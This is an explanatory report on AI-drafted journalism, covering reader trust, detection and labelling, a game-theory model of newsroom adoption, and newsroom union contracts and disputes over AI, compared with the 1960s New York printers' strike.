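Readers can enjoy an article and then think less of it when they learn that AI wrote it. Pachal (2026), in *The Druckenmiller op-ed proves AI detection was never the point*, thinks they take signs of AI as evidence that the writer didn't try very hard, and then doubt the rest. By Pachal's account, critics called Druckenmiller's column low-effort, but nobody argued that he was wrong about the bond market.

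This is often a sensible way to read news. If a story says that the fire chief in Marlow, the invented town, expects slower responses to emergency calls, readers can't check it and have to decide whether to trust whoever produced the sentence. Careful prose used to be modest evidence that a person had spent time on the story. A model can produce the same prose from good notes, bad notes or none, so readers who know that AI wrote it can no longer infer much from the prose. Blind tests measure how well people like the words, not whether they would rely on them to decide how to vote on a fire station.

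Some objections to AI-written news would remain even if the models were more reliable. A subscriber may want their subscription to pay reporters, or may dislike having been misled about who wrote the story.

Readers who doubt an article because they assume nobody went to the meeting would probably be reassured by evidence that somebody did. The label "Maria Lopez attended the meeting and checked this story, which an AI system drafted" is more informative than "produced with AI assistance" and still fits on one line. The experiments on one-line labels offer mild support for this approach, but such a label would need its own test.

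Not disclosing AI use is becoming riskier. Desai and colleagues found that the best general-purpose models now detect AI text about as well as Pangram does, and that one of them costs less than three cents per document, so anyone with a chatbot can check an article. The models can also try to judge whether a text's ideas, which the researchers define as its claims, events and organisation, came from a human or an AI. In texts that combined human ideas with AI prose, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the prose as AI's 81% of the time and the ideas as human 99% of the time. Readers may soon be able to tell that a reporter planned a Cleveland story and ChatGPT wrote it, regardless of the byline.

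### Selling news as human-made

News made without AI looks like a business opportunity, given the gap between 62% and 12% in the Reuters Institute's survey. Some of the AP's customers have asked for it. Readers in the disclosure research suggested "no AI" labels themselves, along with signals covering a whole outlet and notices that expand for readers who want more detail.

People who are comfortable with human-written news may still read it free elsewhere instead of subscribing. Most newspapers that lost their readers over the past 20 years were selling human-written news.

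A "no AI" promise would also commit the newspaper to more than most editors probably want, because it would rule out automatic transcription and headline suggestions, which few readers mind. "Written by people" would be an easier promise to keep, at least for staff reporters, because editors can ask to see their notes and earlier drafts. With outside contributors, the paper would have to decide whether Schnell's essay counts as written by a person. The paper could screen every article with a detector. Pangram's spokesperson gave Albergotti an error rate of 0.01%. At that rate, a paper that checked 10,000 articles written by people would expect to wrongly accuse about one writer.

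No published experiment seems to have tested whether labeling news "written by people" brings in money. A newspaper with a paywall could find out fairly cheaply by showing the label to a random half of its visitors and comparing how many in each half subscribe.

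## Whether resistance can change how newsrooms use AI

When Rinehart told AP staff that resistance was futile, she could have meant any of three things:

- Some newsrooms will adopt AI drafting whatever the others do.
- No newsroom can afford to go without it.
- Journalists can't influence how their employers use it.

Some newsrooms, such as Cleveland.com, have already adopted AI writing. Nick Lichtenberg, the Fortune editor who shares the byline on the magazine's story about the AP's buyouts, has used AI to produce more than 600 stories, according to the Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*. Even the AP reporter who complained about "AI-written slop" conceded that AI might be inevitable. But none of this gives other newsrooms a reason to follow, since they can do well with stories written by people.

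An AP reporter would have more reason to give up resisting if no newsroom could do without AI, or if staff had no influence over the terms of its use. A newsroom's ability to do without AI depends on its rivals and readers, while staff influence depends on what employees and their unions have won so far.

### Two newspapers in one town

Suppose Marlow, the invented town, has two newspapers, the Herald and the Courier. Suppose also, with invented figures, that each makes a profit of $100,000 a year while its reporters write their own stories, and that AI drafting would save either paper $40,000.

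If only one paper adopts AI drafting, some readers will switch papers. In one version of Marlow, readers don't mind who writes the news, so the paper with AI publishes more stories and takes $30,000 of income from its rival. In another version, readers will pay for human writing, so the paper without AI takes $60,000 from the one with it. If both papers adopt AI, they keep their savings and no readers switch. The table gives each paper's profit in thousands of dollars.

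| What the papers do | Readers don't mind who writes | Readers pay for human writing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither uses AI | Herald 100, Courier 100 | Herald 100, Courier 100 |
| Only the Herald uses AI | Herald 170, Courier 70 | Herald 80, Courier 160 |
| Both use AI | Herald 140, Courier 140 | Herald 140, Courier 140 |

If readers don't mind AI-written news and the Herald uses AI, the Courier earns $70,000 without AI and $140,000 with it. The Courier would also earn more with AI than without it if the Herald abstained. If the Courier needs a profit of $80,000 to repay a loan, holding out while the Herald uses AI could force it to close, and its editor would have good reason to call resistance futile.

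If readers pay for human writing, the Courier does better by holding out, earning 160 instead of the 140 it would earn by joining in. The Herald would also have done better not to start. The technology and the savings are the same in both columns, so the better choice depends on how readers spend their money. Real publishers don't know which column applies to them, because polls don't show what readers will pay for.

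Readers also have to know which paper uses AI. If the Herald can publish AI drafts under its reporters' names without anyone noticing, it gets the results in the left-hand column regardless of what its readers would prefer.

Whether newsrooms use AI also depends on who owns them. Both papers earn more when both use AI than when neither does, even if readers would pay for human writing, because the table is based on the assumption that readers with no alternative keep their subscriptions. Two independent papers would struggle to reach that outcome, since each would gain by holding out while the other used AI. A chain that owned both could order them to use AI, and would earn $280,000 in total instead of $200,000. A town with only one newspaper is in much the same position, because its readers can punish the publisher only by cancelling. In Marlow, the chain would earn less with AI than without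 it once cancellations cost each paper more than $40,000.

### How a forecast can help to come true

The Courier's editor has to decide without knowing whether readers will pay for human writing. If the Herald uses AI, the Courier earns 160 by holding out when readers will pay and 70 when they won't. It earns 140 either way by using AI too. Holding out therefore earns more on average only if the editor is more than about 78% sure that readers will pay.

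An editor who is 85% sure therefore does not adopt AI drafting. If an expert then says that resistance is futile, and the editor's confidence falls to 70%, the Courier adopts it even though nothing about its readers has changed. Once both papers have adopted it, nobody in Marlow can subscribe to a paper written by people, so nobody finds out whether readers would have paid for one, and the forecast looks correct even if it was wrong about them.

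One Slack message probably changed few minds, but forecasts like Rinehart's and Döpfner's reach the people who decide how newsrooms use AI. Rinehart had spent years advising local newsrooms on AI, and Döpfner, who runs a large publisher, tells his staff that news organisations must embrace it.

Such beliefs can also change what staff ask for. A union that thinks adoption is certain may settle for better severance pay instead of seeking a say in how the tools work, though it doesn't have to. A newsroom manager who is also a director of the National Union of Journalists of the Philippines told the Reuters Institute that economic pressure will inevitably spread AI writing. He still wanted journalists to push for protection, because he thought public pressure could win concessions.

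A forecast that resistance is futile can't make a model quote a fire chief correctly. A publisher that adopts AI for savings that don't exist should eventually see in its accounts that it isn't saving money.

### The AP's union contract

The AP's journalists had won written limits on AI more than two years before the Slack dispute. The talks were slow. Study Hall's *How The AP News Guild Is Fighting Back* reported that they had lasted over 15 months and that management had "formally denied" the union's request to review the agency's deal with OpenAI. In December 2023 the union announced in News Media Guild's *Bargaining* (2023) that the AP had accepted its proposed wording on AI. The contract took effect on 2 January 2024 and expires on 2 January 2027, according to News Media Guild's *Summary of changes Editorial Unit* (2024). It has three main provisions on generative AI:

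- Employees may use it to help gather news, for example by collecting, organising or recording information, as long as they follow the AP's ethical standards.
- The AP may use it to produce news "only with the direct involvement and oversight of employees", again in line with AP standards.
- The AP may not use it "to enable the layoff of an employee or the elimination of a position" that the contract covers, or to eliminate employees' benefits.

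These terms would probably allow what Rinehart described, so the angry reporters had better protection against losing their jobs to AI than against losing the writing. A reporter who gives notes to a model, reads the draft and corrects it is still directly involved and overseeing the work. The rule against a model writing the story comes from the AP's own standards, which management can revise without waiting for a new contract.

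The ban on layoffs is stronger, but its scope depends on what "enable" means. Suppose the AP cut ten reporters because newspapers had cancelled their subscriptions, and the remaining staff then used AI to do the same reporting. The union would say AI had enabled the cuts, while the AP would say it had run out of money and was coping as best it could. Without internal documents, an outsider would struggle to tell who was right.

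Tony Winton, the union's executive director, told the Reuters Institute that the contract language was good, but that deciding which uses of AI to allow was "the more difficult issue". A group of members wanted to discuss it with the AP.

In early April 2026, about a month after Semafor published the Slack messages, the union said that the AP had ignored a request to bargain over AI. The AP had no immediate comment, Bauder and Lichtenberg reported. American employers have to bargain with unions over pay, hours and working conditions, but they usually don't have to reopen subjects settled by a current contract. Whether the AP had a duty to answer therefore depends on exactly what the union asked for, which the union has not made public. Even if the AP had no such duty, refusing to discuss AI would be a poor way to calm a newsroom that had just read Rinehart's messages.

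The AP will find the subject of AI harder to avoid when the contract expires. Employers must generally keep most of an expired contract's terms in force while they negotiate a new one, so the limits on AI should not lapse on 3 January. But either side can then try to change them.

### Job cuts at the AP

The AP announced several rounds of cuts in 2026, soon after the dispute, but AI was not the published reason for all of them.

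| Date | Jobs affected | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | More than 120 US staff received buyout offers, by the union's count | Fewer newspaper customers and a shift towards video |
| July 2026 | The AP said further layoffs were likely | A new production hub in India |
| November 2026 | Eight US photo-editing jobs | Moving the work to new staff in India |

A buyout pays an employee to leave voluntarily. Julie Pace, the AP's executive editor, told staff that the April changes would affect less than 5% of its news staff worldwide, mostly in the US. She said the AP had decided earlier in the year to move faster, before it learned that the newspaper chain Lee Enterprises wanted to leave its AP contract early. According to Bauder and Lichtenberg, the AP still had remnants of a staffing structure it had built mainly to supply newspapers and broadcasters in individual states.

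The union said hundreds of AP journalists were willing to adapt, but management would not give them suitable training and tools. Instead, it said, the AP got rid of experienced staff while continuing to "flirt with artificial intelligence".

It is reasonable to blame AI for the cuts only if someone can name the work a model took over. Nobody did so in April, whereas the AP could point to lost customers and falling revenue. AI may have made the cuts easier to consider, but that is very different from a model replacing 120 journalists.

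Cheaper labour is a more likely explanation for the later cuts than AI. *AP Defends Offshoring Production Jobs to India as More Layoffs Loom* (Ray, 2026) reports that Pace defended the India hub in a memo to staff and acknowledged that it would probably lead to more layoffs. She pointed out that other news organisations had been expanding in India too. In November the AP told the union that it would eliminate eight photo-editing positions in the US and hire people in India to do the work, which suggests that AI could not do it.

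The union called the November plan a breach of its contract and asked for an arbitrator, an outsider whose ruling binds both sides, according to Katz (2026) in *AP News Labor Group Blasts Agency's Photo Layoffs in Move to India*. The union has some reason for optimism, because in September an arbitrator ruled that Oxford University Press had violated its contract with the same union when it laid off 13 workers in 2024. According to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Oxford University Press Workers Win Historic Offshoring Case*, Winton said the ruling vindicated language in many NewsGuild contracts that limits offshoring. But the AP has a separate contract, and the Oxford workers waited about two years for a decision.

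Even a perfect AI clause would not have protected the photo editors, because an employer that promises not to replace people with software can still replace them with lower-paid people. Outside the AP, too, job losses from AI seem to have been limited so far. Around two-thirds of the media managers in a Reuters Institute survey said they had cut no jobs because of AI, and none of the unions the institute interviewed in April 2026 knew of a member whom AI had replaced.

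### Politico and McClatchy

Few American journalists have even the AP's level of protection. By March 2026, three years after the first such agreements, 57 of the NewsGuild's 283 contracts at US news organisations mentioned AI, Bauder reported. Many journalists have no union contract, and a 2022 Pew Research Center survey found that only about one in six belonged to a union. The Plain Dealer no longer had a union newsroom, so Quinn could set up his rewrite desk without bargaining over it.

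Politico's case shows what a contract can do when the employer ignores it. Its journalists' first contract, from 2024, requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect their duties or could lead to layoffs. AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

That year Politico launched two products without giving the notice. Live Summaries posted AI-written coverage of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate near the top of the homepage, without human editing. Report-Builder let subscribers generate 500-word policy reports that cited journalists' work, also without editorial review. Both produced factual errors. In August 2024 the union filed grievances, formal complaints that Politico had broken its contract.

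An arbitrator ruled for the union in November 2025, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). He found that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". The union announced in NewsGuild's *VICTORY* that, after months of further talks, Politico had agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries.

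The Politico ruling is good evidence that staff can influence the terms on which newsrooms use AI. The journalists forced Döpfner's Axel Springer, one of the news owners most enthusiastic about AI, to retreat. But Politico had made their case unusually easy by skipping both the notice and the editing. An AI rewrite desk would be much harder to stop under the same contract if management gave 60 days' notice, bargained and had people check every draft. The ruling also came 15 months after the complaint, a long time to leave a faulty product in front of readers.

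The union said it had more than 270 members at Politico and its sister publication in December 2025, and more than 225 when it announced the shutdown. The union did not explain the difference in either announcement, but the unit shrank despite winning the argument over two AI tools.

McClatchy offers something closer to a controlled comparison, because it gave its Content Scaling Agent, which repackages reporters' stories, to newsrooms with and without union contracts. At the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which had no union, the repackaged stories credited the reporter by name and added "Produced with AI assistance". At the Sacramento Bee, whose new contract included AI terms, reporters could keep their names off these stories, Columbia Journalism Review found.

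Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, said the company would put reporters' bylines on stories made with the AI tool wherever a contract did not prohibit it. So the Bee's contract changed the bylines, but McClatchy still used the tool in Sacramento.

Management's insistence on using AI led to more organised resistance at McClatchy's Pennsylvania newsroom. AI-written posts there first carried a generic byline, but in February 2026 McClatchy began putting reporters' names on them. By late April a handful of the journalists were discussing a union, according to NewsGuild's *Journalists rapidly unionize after Pennsylvania newsroom rolls out AI*. McClatchy agreed to let an independent party check the signed union cards.

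Unions at several other McClatchy papers, including the Miami Herald and the Kansas City Star, filed grievances claiming that the company had introduced the tool without the notice their contracts require. Management presented the tool to staff as "a powerful addition to our toolbox", according to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*. No outcome of the grievances is public.

Refusing alone is harder than refusing as a group. Bryan Clark, an opinion writer and union officer at the Idaho Statesman, told Columbia Journalism Review that reporters who kept their names off AI versions feared falling behind in page views, which their managers track. If everyone refuses under a contract, managers can't compare them with colleagues who cooperate.

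Clark's union had also been negotiating with McClatchy since mid-2025. CJR's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026) reports that the company agreed that generative AI would not interview sources or submit public records requests, but refused to promise not to publish deepfakes, to put an AI ethics policy in the contract, or to set rules for correcting AI's mistakes.

McClatchy also struck out a sentence requiring human direction and editorial review for anything "created by" generative AI, and suggested "substantially created" instead. The added word could exempt a lot of text. If a reporter writes ten paragraphs and a model adds two, the story is arguably not substantially created by AI, so the requirement might not cover those two paragraphs even if they contain an invented quote.

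### What the contracts allow

Unions advertise their victories with phrases like "strong protections", which can mean very different things. The useful test for the AP dispute is whether a contract would stop an employer from having an AI model draft stories from reporters' notes.

Several news organizations have recently agreed to limits on AI. ABC News agreed not to lay off current employees because of generative AI and to give notice before introducing it, CJR reported. The New Republic accepted that AI may be a "complementary tool" in editorial work but not the primary tool for creating it, according to NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*. The Seattle Times agreed during contract talks that AI would not interview sources or write stories. Its journalists still picketed in September 2026 because other staff, such as copy editors and photographers,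 had no such protection, Kaste (2026) reported in *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI, calling for job protections*.

Staff at the Philadelphia Inquirer ratified a three-year contract by 156 votes to 4 in autumn 2026. The contract bans realistic AI images and videos for editorial purposes and bars the company from using AI to imitate employees without their consent, according to Editor & Publisher's *Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails*. Employees can take their bylines off AI-generated content. The contract also requires that union members take part in developing the AI tools and in "creating or verifying" the tools' output.

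| Newsroom | Main term that affects AI drafting | Would it stop AI drafting from notes? |
|---|---|---|
| AP | Employees must be directly involved and oversee the work | Probably not |
| Politico | 60 days' notice, bargaining and human oversight | It could delay it |
| ABC News | Notice, and no AI layoffs of current staff | No |
| Philadelphia Inquirer | Union members create or verify AI content | Probably not |
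| New Republic | AI may not be the primary tool for creating editorial work | Probably |
| Seattle Times (agreed in talks) | AI will not write stories | Yes |

The Seattle Times agreement is the clearest evidence that staff can influence the terms. The paper has the usual financial worries of American newspapers, yet it accepted almost exactly what the angry AP reporters wanted. It may have had no plans to use AI drafting anyway, since most large papers don't, but the promise could still be useful if the paper is tempted later.

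Most of the other agreements regulate AI drafting without forbidding it. Under the Inquirer's terms, the company could set up something like Cleveland's rewrite desk if union members did the checking. But a reporter such as Kaitlin Durbin, who found her name on an AI-assisted story she had never seen, would have had the right to remove her byline, not just ask for a correction.

### Why employers avoid written promises

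ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, had been negotiating a first contract with about 150 staff since December 2023. Its spokesman, Tyson Evans, explained management's refusal by telling Bauder it would be "a mistake to freeze editorial decisions" in a contract that lasts for years. Management offered larger severance packages if AI led to layoffs, which it considered unlikely.

Rapid changes in AI can make contract terms outdated. A contract signed in early 2023 might have banned tools that reporters now rely on to search documents. But a contract can include a date for reopening the AI terms, or require regular meetings, as ABC's does. The same changes also give staff a reason to want protection, since they can't foresee what a manager will ask of them next year.

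ProPublica's staff went on strike for 24 hours on 8 April 2026, after 92% of union members voted to let their negotiators call one. They wanted the right to refuse an AI tool without punishment if they believed in good faith that it would introduce errors, slow them down or break ProPublica's own ethical guidelines. They also wanted seniority rules for layoffs and protection from dismissal without good reason, according to Poynter (2026). ProPublica has never laid anyone off, so the dispute was about future risks.

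The company had published its AI principles the month before. It said it had sent them to the union first and received "no meaningful edits". Mark Olalde, a reporter on the bargaining committee, replied that the union had no real power to change them. The union filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law. The strike did not bring an immediate agreement. At the end of April, Columbia Journalism Review reported that the union could call four more days of strikes.

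Managers at the New York Times took a similar position in their own negotiations. The paper's published principles already require human guidance and review when its newsroom uses generative AI, but in late April managers refused to put that requirement in the contract because they wanted flexibility. The union had complained about the paper's AI standards after the plagiarised book review. A company loses little by putting its own rule in a contract, unless it thinks it may want to change the rule or doesn't want an arbitrator to enforce it.

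Reuters resisted for longer and then moved. Its American journalists had worked under an expired contract since December 2025. NewsGuild's *Unionized journalists at Reuters overwhelmingly authorize strike* (2026) listed three AI proposals that management had rejected:

- adequate human oversight of AI-generated content
- reasonable compensation for people whose jobs AI eliminates
- a share of the money Reuters makes by licensing their work to AI companies

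On 16 November, nearly 96% of the Reuters unit's almost 300 members took part in a strike vote, and 94% of those voted yes. A strike would have been the union's first open-ended one at Reuters since 1980, according to *Reuters journalists authorize strike amid concerns over AI protections and wages* (Culpepper, 2026). *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract Touting 12% Wage Lift* (Lindsay, 2026) reported that the union and Reuters announced a tentative agreement on 7 December, with a 12% pay rise over three years and new "guardrails" on AI.

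The strike threat probably helped, since a year of talks had produced no deal and three more weeks did. It is harder to say how much it helped with AI, because pay and managers doing union members' work were also in dispute, and a union may concede on one issue to win on another. The AP's journalists can still take some encouragement from the result, since Reuters is one of the AP's closest rivals and their own contract is about to expire.

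### New York's newspaper printers

Printers at New York's newspapers faced a similar forecast in the 1960s. They set type on Linotype machines, which cast each line of a story in hot metal. By then, punched paper tape could run the machines without a printer at the keyboard, and news agencies, including the AP, could send the tape's contents by wire. The printers' union, led by Bertram Powers, went on strike in December 1962 over pay, hours and automation. The city's main newspapers stopped publishing for 114 days.

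The printers kept limiting automation for another decade. In 1974 they agreed to let the New York Times and the Daily News automate typesetting, and in return the newspapers guaranteed roughly 1,800 printers work until they retired. The Times produced its last hot-metal edition in July 1978, and many of its printers retrained to paste up pages from computer-set type.

The printers' resistance delayed automation and shifted some of its cost to the publishers. The printers kept the old system going for more than ten years after tape could have replaced some of their work. When the change came, the publishers had to keep paying people whose skills they no longer needed, which was valuable to a 45-year-old printer with a mortgage, even if he missed his Linotype.

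The guarantee did not save the printers' trade. It covered printers who already had jobs, and the publishers didn't have to train successors. Computers took over typesetting, and in time journalists prepared their own copy for the page. The printers' national union merged in 1987 into the Communications Workers of America, to which the NewsGuild now also belongs.

The strike probably also hurt the weaker newspapers, because the shutdown lasted nearly four months. New York had seven major daily newspapers when the strike began and three by the end of 1967, though television and the move to the suburbs were hurting newspapers anyway.

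ABC's promise to its current employees is a modern version of the printers' bargain. It protects the people who do the work now but lets the company do the work differently after they leave. The AP's clause is broader on paper because it protects positions as well as people. The Seattle Times agreement protects the writing itself, which the printers could not do for typesetting.

The printers had more power than most reporters have now because newspapers couldn't appear without them, which gave Powers leverage in 1974. If the AP's American reporters walked out, the agency would still have its managers, its foreign staff and, if it chose to use them, language models. The old publishers could also afford to keep hundreds of surplus printers on the payroll for decades, but a local paper that can't pay a reporter to cover Geauga County can't offer its staff that kind of security.

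Reporters have one argument that the printers lacked, which is that AI drafting can change the words of a story and sometimes the facts. Readers had little reason to care whether a person or a tape had set the type, since the story was the same. At Politico, the AI's errors helped the union win.

That argument will weaken if the models become more accurate. Under union rules, printers sometimes set duplicate type for advertisements that had arrived ready to print, then melted it down unused. Human review is useful while reviewers are still finding invented quotes, but if they check drafts for a year and find nothing wrong, publishers will start comparing it to the printers' duplicate work.
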